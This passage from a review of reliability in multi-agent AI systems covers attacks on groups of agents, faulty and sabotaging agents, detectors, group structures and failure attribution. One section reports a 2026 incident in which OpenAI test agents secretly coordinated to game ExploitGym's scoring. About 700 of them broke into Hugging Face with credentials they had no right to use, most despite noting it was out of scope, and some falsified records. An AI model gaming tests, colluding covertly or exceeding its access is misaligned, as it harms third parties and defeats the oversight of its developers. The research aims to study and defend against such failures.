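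Capture need not be permanent. When the researchers replaced six attackers with fresh honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, the average returned to near its original level. In their fitted model, a small rise in everyone's rate of dismissal produces a smaller rise in the next step, so the effect of the attack dies out. The largest estimated response was 0.904 times the original rise, and any value below 1 guarantees recovery in the model. But the margin of error extends above 1, and a group with a stronger response could remain in a second stable state after the attackers have gone.

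Sharing reasons made attacks less effective, but it could also move the group closer to the outcome the attackers wanted. When three attackers argued for dismissing the alert with the missing record, the rate rose by 0.21 if honest agents couldn't see each other's reasons and hardly changed if they could. On the other alert, with six attackers, visible reasons again weakened the attack, but they also raised dismissals when there was no attack. Those groups reached capture 39 rounds earlier on average than groups that saw random words in place of reasons.

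### Seven hundred agents join an attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their findings appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

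OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but some found a place to leave each other messages. About 1,200 eventually used it, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Many looked for a way to make the scoring program accept a failed task, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

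| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent with an impossible task posts a request for help, and 53 agents are posting within three hours |
| 9 July | Another agent begins assigning work to others and eventually directs projects involving hundreds of them |
| 10 July, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent gains access to files on a Hugging Face server, and another soon repeats this and posts the method |
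| 11 July, 08:00–09:00 | More agents join the attack than in any other hour |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Agents gain deeper access, and most of the board's messages concern the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running at once, for reasons the investigators don't know |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the board (58%) took part in the attack, but some of the 1,200 had stopped running before it began. Of 533 agents that were on the board in the hours before the attack and could have joined, over 90% did. Agents typically found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so this higher figure is also biased and doesn't show that nine out of ten of OpenAI's agents would join an attack if they had the chance.

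Very few agents declined to join the attack, though many that took part had noted in their reasoning that it was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. In a separate case, an agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and sought the board's consent, but ethical objections stopped the plan.

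### Spread or a shared disposition?

Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board after one of them showed that the attack worked, and agents that arrived later joined quickly. This timing looks like spread, but agents can learn of an opportunity from a post without changing their goals. If hundreds of agents are already trying to find out how the scoring works, they will all respond when they read that someone has found a promising source.

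Several facts suggest that the agents' goal came before their contact with each other and had a common cause. Many agents had started trying to cheat before they met any others. Some had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that started the main one didn't know about the earlier board. About 95% of the attackers ran the same internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of them probably had very similar dispositions. They also had similar tasks, which were often impossible.

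The reasons agents gave are consistent with this. Wijk and colleagues had language models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, allowing several reasons for each. The models identified an interest in the scoring in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

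Other conduct is hard to explain without influence between agents. Some agents did the opposite of free-riding and risked or gave up their own tasks to get information for the rest. An agent without peers would have had no reason to do this. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to postpone it. Another reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would "save hundreds". The first agent decided to go ahead, although the investigators couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

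Even here, a shared disposition may have contributed. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent with that training might treat a stranger's request as a legitimate assignment. The records don't show that a single drifted agent corrupted 700 sound ones. Most plausibly, the agents already shared the aim of cheating and a readiness to cooperate, while the target, the methods and the division of labour spread through the board.

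That interpretation depends on an investigation with serious limits. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and estimate that these cover a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, in small tests as far as the investigators could tell. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the reading, and Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

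The agreed scope did not include how the behavior arose in training. The investigators also had no access to the internal model that most of the attackers ran, so they couldn't test whether an agent running that model would have attacked Hugging Face on its own if it had found the same opening.

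## Whether the faulty member is found and the damage limited

Wijk and colleagues investigated after the attack was over, but a working group has to deal with a faulty member during the run, using only what its members can see. Dealing with D's false note about the time-zone test takes four abilities. Agent A has to notice that something is wrong, name D as the source, repair the damage by deleting the note and fixing the bug, and avoid accusing innocent agents such as C, who skipped the test only because of the note.

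A group can have some of these abilities without the others. An agent that reruns the test can fix the bug without knowing who wrote the note, and a filter that removes extreme proposals from a vote doesn't identify the faulty agent. Agent A can also correctly accuse agent D but leave the note in the file.

### A bad cook in a team of four

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) is the most detailed test of these abilities. Four agents played a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which they had 180 seconds to serve as many soups as possible. Player 1 fetched onions, Player 2 fetched tomatoes, Player 3 sliced, and Player 4 cooked and served. They could chat, but the clock kept running while they did.

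In most episodes, Player 2 had hidden instructions to misbehave in one of three ways. The "Reneger" promised one thing in the chat and did another. The "Misallocator" took over other players' jobs. The "Disruptor" put half-finished ingredients on out-of-the-way tables so that the next player had to walk further. Each misbehaved in about 30% of the relevant steps. The 720 episodes covered three kitchen layouts, four conditions (the three types of misbehavior and one without a faulty agent) and two sets of instructions for the other players, with 30 repetitions of each combination.

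The table gives the results under the ordinary instructions, which asked players to point out bottlenecks.

| Player 2 | Soups served | First sign of awareness (action step, out of 250) | Named | Named, with the problem described in the same message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Reneger | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

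Heo and colleagues conclude that teams nearly always identify the faulty member. The column for naming is weak evidence of this. A message counted if it directed a correction at Player 2, and "Player 2, bring the tomato slice to the board now" is also an ordinary request to the player in charge of tomatoes. Moreover, when the software detected a possible stall, it made an agent write a message, and the instructions required that message to address one teammate by name. If agents picked that teammate at random, six such messages would include Player 2 with a probability of

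$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 91\%.$$

The researchers coded messages only in episodes with a faulty Player 2, so there is no comparison rate for episodes with a sound Player 2.

The last column is more informative because the message had to describe what had gone wrong. The Reneger's fault was easiest to describe because its latest promise contradicted what everyone could see on the board. The Disruptor's damage showed up several steps later, as a missing ingredient somewhere else. In 64 of 90 episodes with a Disruptor, players repeated the same request without adding information.

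Teams with a Reneger clearly served soups faster after the first sign of awareness. The gain was smaller and less stable with a Misallocator, and with a Disruptor the confidence interval included zero. The teams could not correct or remove Player 2, whose actions ignored the chat by design, so they could only work around it. In episodes with a Reneger, 48% of the corrections were messages in which the speaker took over a job.

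Heo and colleagues argue that recovery depends on naming the faulty agent and describing the problem in one message. Their averages fit this claim, since teams that did both against a Reneger served 6.4 soups, while the published figures imply about 4.8 for teams that only named it. But the gap is only about half a soup for the other two kinds of faulty agent. A problem that is easy to describe is probably also easy to work around, and some layouts may make it easier to do both. Researchers could test the claim by giving some teams a correct diagnosis through the chat and comparing their recovery with that of the other teams.

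Teams also took longer to notice a faulty agent near the end of the pipeline. In a small pilot with 15 episodes per position, they took 118 to 138 steps to show awareness of a Disruptor in the last two positions, compared with 72 to 77 in the first two. Heo and colleagues suggest that teams first blamed the players at the start of the pipeline, who were innocent when the Disruptor was further along.

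### What vigilance costs

In the other half of the episodes, the sound players had stronger instructions to work out who was causing a breakdown and confront that player. This changed the number of soups as follows:

| Player 2 | Ordinary instructions | Stronger instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Teams without a faulty member lost 37.5% of their output. Heo and colleagues report from the chat logs that players mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure. Each accusation interrupted both the player who wrote it and the player who had to answer. The researchers measured the output lost to these false accusations but did not count how often they occurred.

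The stronger instructions would therefore pay off only if faulty members were very common. Let $\pi$ be the share of teams that contain a Disruptor, with the rest sound. The instructions gain 2.1 soups in the first group and lose 3.0 in the second, so they help on average if

$$2.1\,\pi > 3.0\,(1-\pi), \quad \text{i.e. if } \pi > 0.59.$$

If the faulty agents were an even mix of the three kinds, the threshold would be about 73%.

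Even the benefit of stronger instructions is uncertain, because the figures for ordinary instructions in this comparison don't match those in the first table. With a Disruptor, teams average 2.7 soups in this comparison, which uses 30 pairs of episodes per row, but 4.7 in the first table, which averages over 90 episodes. Heo and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 4.7 is the better estimate, the 4.8 soups under stronger instructions are hardly an improvement. Teams without a faulty member would still make about a third fewer soups (5.0 instead of 7.4).

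All four players in these tests ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The three kinds ranked much the same by damage with two other GPT-5.4 models, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but the researchers didn't measure recovery or the harm from vigilance with them. Groups that had to agree on a number also did worse when their prompt mentioned malicious agents, so the harm isn't limited to the kitchen tests. It may depend on how specific the instruction is, since the warning that stopped mind viruses described one recognisable pattern, whereas "find out who is to blame" applies to any delay.

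### When most alarms are false

Vigilance can cost a lot even when the detector is good, because most agents are sound. Suppose that 1 agent in 100 is faulty, and that a detector flags 90% of faulty agents and 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 agents, it flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. The share of flagged agents that are really faulty is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\%.$$

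Removing every flagged agent would remove 5.5 sound agents for each faulty one, which makes sense only if a faulty agent does more than 5.5 times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. If the alarm only leads someone to rerun a test, a false alarm does little harm.

Adding a second detector with the same error rates, and acting only when both raise an alarm, raises the share to 77% if their errors are independent. This rule also lets 19% of faulty agents through instead of 10%. The gain would be smaller if the detectors were two copies of one model.

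Detectors whose accuracy has been measured have the same problem. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a detector for runs in which a customer-service agent left its task unfinished without any error message. It compares the model's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. When set to flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of the detector's alarms would be correct if 5% of runs fail, and only 6% if 1% fail. These figures imply that it catches about 63% of failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs a person reads first.

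Asking another language model for a verdict worked worse. The judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, called 99% of the runs failures. Because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, a judge like this is right about nine times out of ten even if it can't tell failed runs from successful ones. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at ranking failed runs above successful ones. These runs involved single agents, but an agent that accuses every colleague would look just as accurate in a test where most of the colleagues were faulty.

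### One faulty agent in a chain, a mesh or a hierarchy

A group's structure can also limit the damage, even if no agent suspects another of being faulty. The standard reference, Huang, Zhou and colleagues' *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), compares six existing systems, two for each of three structures. The researchers made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by altering its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging texts.

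Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where an agent at the top receives the others' work, by 10.5% in flat ones (meshes) and by 23.7% in linear ones (chains). The ranking was the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and for both ways of creating faults. (The paper's conclusion gives the hierarchical losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, without explaining the difference.)

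With two systems per structure, it is hard to know whether the structure caused the ranking. One of the flat systems had only two agents, and the other was a single model playing several characters. One linear and one flat system did only the programming task, where faults did the most damage, while both hierarchical systems did all four. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical result to the top agent seeing several answers to the same question. That advantage comes from having a second answer, so a hierarchy whose workers all do different jobs wouldn't have it.

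Later work supports this reading. McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, rebuilt one of the linear systems with newer models and told its engineer to plant subtle bugs. In the original design, a tester at the end could report bugs but not change the code. McAllister and colleagues compared this with a version in which the tester's report went to one more agent, a fixer. The table gives the share of 164 short programming problems solved:

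| Model | Sound engineer, no fixer | Saboteur, no fixer | Saboteur, fixer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 84.1% | 60.4% | 81.1% |

A chain is evidently not fragile in itself. Without a fixer, the largest Qwen model lost 53.7 points because it was good at sabotage, and with one it lost 0.6. The experiment partly replicates Huang and colleagues' linear result and corrects its interpretation. An important limit is that the fixer ran the same model as the engineer. That model can solve nearly all of these problems alone, so the fixer could write a new solution without understanding the sabotage. In a large repository, it would usually have to find the bug first. McAllister and colleagues also never made the fixer itself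 faulty.

Huang and colleagues tried similar remedies on another linear system, with three agents. They told every agent to challenge what it received, and added an inspector that checked and corrected all messages. With a saboteur, the system solved 43.3% of the programming problems without these remedies and 75.0% with both. When no agent was faulty, the remedies barely changed the score (76.2% without them and 76.8% with both). The results probably differ from those in the kitchen because arguing there takes time away from cooking, whereas agents can argue over a programming task without running out of time, and the score ignores the extra tokens they use.

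Huang and colleagues report that code comments falsely marking a bug as fixed could mislead all six systems. In one case, a system spotted an error in a piece of code, but accepted the same error once there was such a comment beside it.

### Why another study ranks the structures differently

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found nearly the opposite order. When faults were present, flat groups completed 53.0% of their tasks, linear groups 3.3% and hierarchical groups 3.2%. But the faults were lost, delayed or damaged messages between agents that were working properly, so the study doesn't directly contradict Huang and colleagues.

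Nearly all of the flat groups' advantage came from faults that occurred when an agent handed its evidence to the agent that checked it or made the decision. In the flat groups, the receiving agent could often get the evidence another way. When the fault affected earlier messages, the three structures differed by less than a percentage point. Changing to a flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

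Huang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues disagree about which structure protects a group, but in both studies damage stays limited if the agent that decides has a second source that the fault hasn't reached. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, that source was another worker's answer to the same question, and in Zhou and colleagues' flat groups it was another route to the evidence. Consistent with this, *ResMAS* (2026) reports that groups withstood random agent failures better when they had more agents and more links. Links can also carry false claims, so they should help most when the sources are independent.

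Damaged messages are also hard to notice. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, because the rest still read like a complete message.

### A hub that filters and broadcasts

In a star-shaped group, the orchestrator at the hub can stop a worker's mistake before it reaches anyone else. But the orchestrator's own mistakes reach every worker, and workers who don't see the whole task can't easily correct them. In Xie and colleagues' star-shaped groups, the claim planted at the hub spread to every worker.

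Whether a hub is worth having depends on how reliable it is and on what counts as success. Suppose that each worker gets its part wrong with probability $p$ and a sound hub catches a fraction $d$ of wrong parts. The hub itself is faulty with probability $h$, and then it spoils everything. The expected share of spoiled parts is

$$h + (1-h)\,p\,(1-d),$$

compared with $p$ without a hub. With $p = h = 5\%$ and $d = 80\%$, the share is 5.95%, so the hub does slightly more harm than good. But if there are four parts and the job fails when any of them is wrong, the hub reduces the chance of failure from 18.5% to 8.7%. A faulty hub spoils all four parts at once, which is no worse for such a job than spoiling one.

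Huang and colleagues tested whether a faulty instructor does more damage than a faulty worker. The two-agent system solved 25.3% of programming problems with a faulty instructor and 29.3% with a faulty worker. A five-agent chain solved 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer. As expected, both systems did worse when the faulty agent was the one giving instructions, but the differences were only seven or eight problems out of 164 and could be chance.

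### The first wrong step and the decisive one

If a group hasn't caught its fault in time, someone can still attempt failure attribution afterwards. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this task into a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 groups of agents, labelled by hand. The label marks the decisive error, which is a mistake whose correction would have saved the run. If $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the run $\tau$ with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected, the error is decisive if

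$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If several errors qualify, the label goes to the earliest. This needn't be the first mistake in the log, as a short version of the repository's failure shows:

1. C opens the wrong log, notices and closes it.
2. D misreads another log and writes the false note.
3. C reads the note and skips the time-zone test.
4. B reports that the repository is repaired.

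Step 1 is the first mistake, but C had corrected it. The failure becomes visible at step 4, where B only passes on the contents of the notes file. Correcting step 2 would have prevented the failure, because C would then have investigated the test. Correcting step 3 would also have prevented it, so there are two decisive errors, and D's is the one labelled.

The definition is inexact because it depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make step 1 decisive as well, since D's note would then also be correct. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) instead let the run continue from the corrected step, which rules out step 1. Under this version, some failures have no decisive error.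 For example, if D's note hides one bug and B independently introduces another, correcting only one of the mistakes still leaves a broken program.

People also find the labelling hard. Zhang and colleagues' three annotators spent 84 hours on it in total, and before discussing their labels, each was unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

### How well programs find the culprit

The best of the original methods, which gave the log to a language model, named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Accuracy is higher for agents partly because the right agent is easier to identify than the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that an agent usually acts many times in a log, so a program can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

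Results have improved since, and Naagarajan and Streif compared them with rules that never read the log, such as "always name the last step". The table gives the share of steps identified correctly in the two parts of Who&When:

| | Groups designed by people (58 logs) | Groups designed by a program (126 logs) |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule that reads nothing | 12% (last step) | 16% (first step) |
| Original benchmark, 2025 | 9% | 26% |
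| Best published result in the 2026 audit | 28% | 52% |

The best systems have some real ability to find the faulty step, but they still miss it in about half or more of the failures. Liao and colleagues claim further gains of 3.45 and 4.40 points over the previous best in their own comparison. With 58 logs, 3.45 points is two more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

The method starts at the step where the failure becomes visible, traces back which earlier outputs fed into it, and marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It looks for loops separately because a livelock may not contain a false claim to trace. A language model then considers up to four candidates and judges whether repairing each would have saved the run. The method doesn't rerun anything to check, so these judgments are untested.

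Two other systems use models trained specifically to locate the fault. *StepFinder* (2026) outperformed language-model judges on both parts of Who&When. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% accuracy in identifying the faulty agent and 63.9% in identifying the faulty step, but it used a different dataset, so these figures don't show that it beats the systems in the table.

Naagarajan and Streif also found that a high score can come from the way people label failures. In some of their customer-service data, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those agents had given up, and the labelling convention put the error at the point where they did so. For one model, the researchers replayed every failed run to find the action after which the goal became unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such an action. On those 66, naming the last step was hardly better than guessing.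 To find out whether its attribution tool works, a team should therefore test it on failures it can replay.

### Dividing the blame

The two locks have no single culprit, but an investigator can still divide the blame. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide it among all the actions in a run. They studied simulated economies, financial markets and social networks in which something extreme happened, such as a market crash. Their program replaces some of the recorded actions with safe ones, reruns the simulation and measures how much the risk falls. It does this for many combinations and divides the total risk $R_T$ by calculating a Shapley value for each action, rather than for each agent:

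$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(a_{i,t}).$$

Here $\phi(a_{i,t})$ is the contribution of agent $i$'s action at time $t$. Summing these values over time gives each agent's share of the blame, and summing them over agents at each moment shows when the risk arose.

In the simulated economies, most of the risk had typically built up long before the event, when 46% to 79% of the run remained, depending on the model. In the social networks, it arose almost immediately before the event. An investigator who read only the last few steps would therefore have found the cause in the social networks but missed it in the economies.

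Tang and colleagues try only a sample of the possible combinations. In a test with 20 actions, estimates from 1,000 samples were usually very close to the exact values. The harder requirements are a simulation that can be rerun, a numerical measure of risk, and an expert to decide what the safe action would have been. A code repository meets the first two fairly well, since a program can restore its files and count failing tests.

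In the deadlock, the group fails only if both A and B take their first lock, so each gets half of the blame. Two unrelated bugs that would each break the program on their own also get half each. Failures with the same scores can therefore need different repairs, because changing either agent's action ends the deadlock, but both bugs have to be fixed.

The method can also miss the source of a fault that spreads. When the program replaces one action, it replays the actions it has kept exactly as recorded, even if the agent would now have acted differently. If it replaces D's false note with a correct one, C still skips the test in the replay and the run still fails. If the program makes C run the test, the run succeeds whether or not D's note is false. D's Shapley value is therefore zero, and the method assigns all the blame to C, although C would have run the test if the note had been right.
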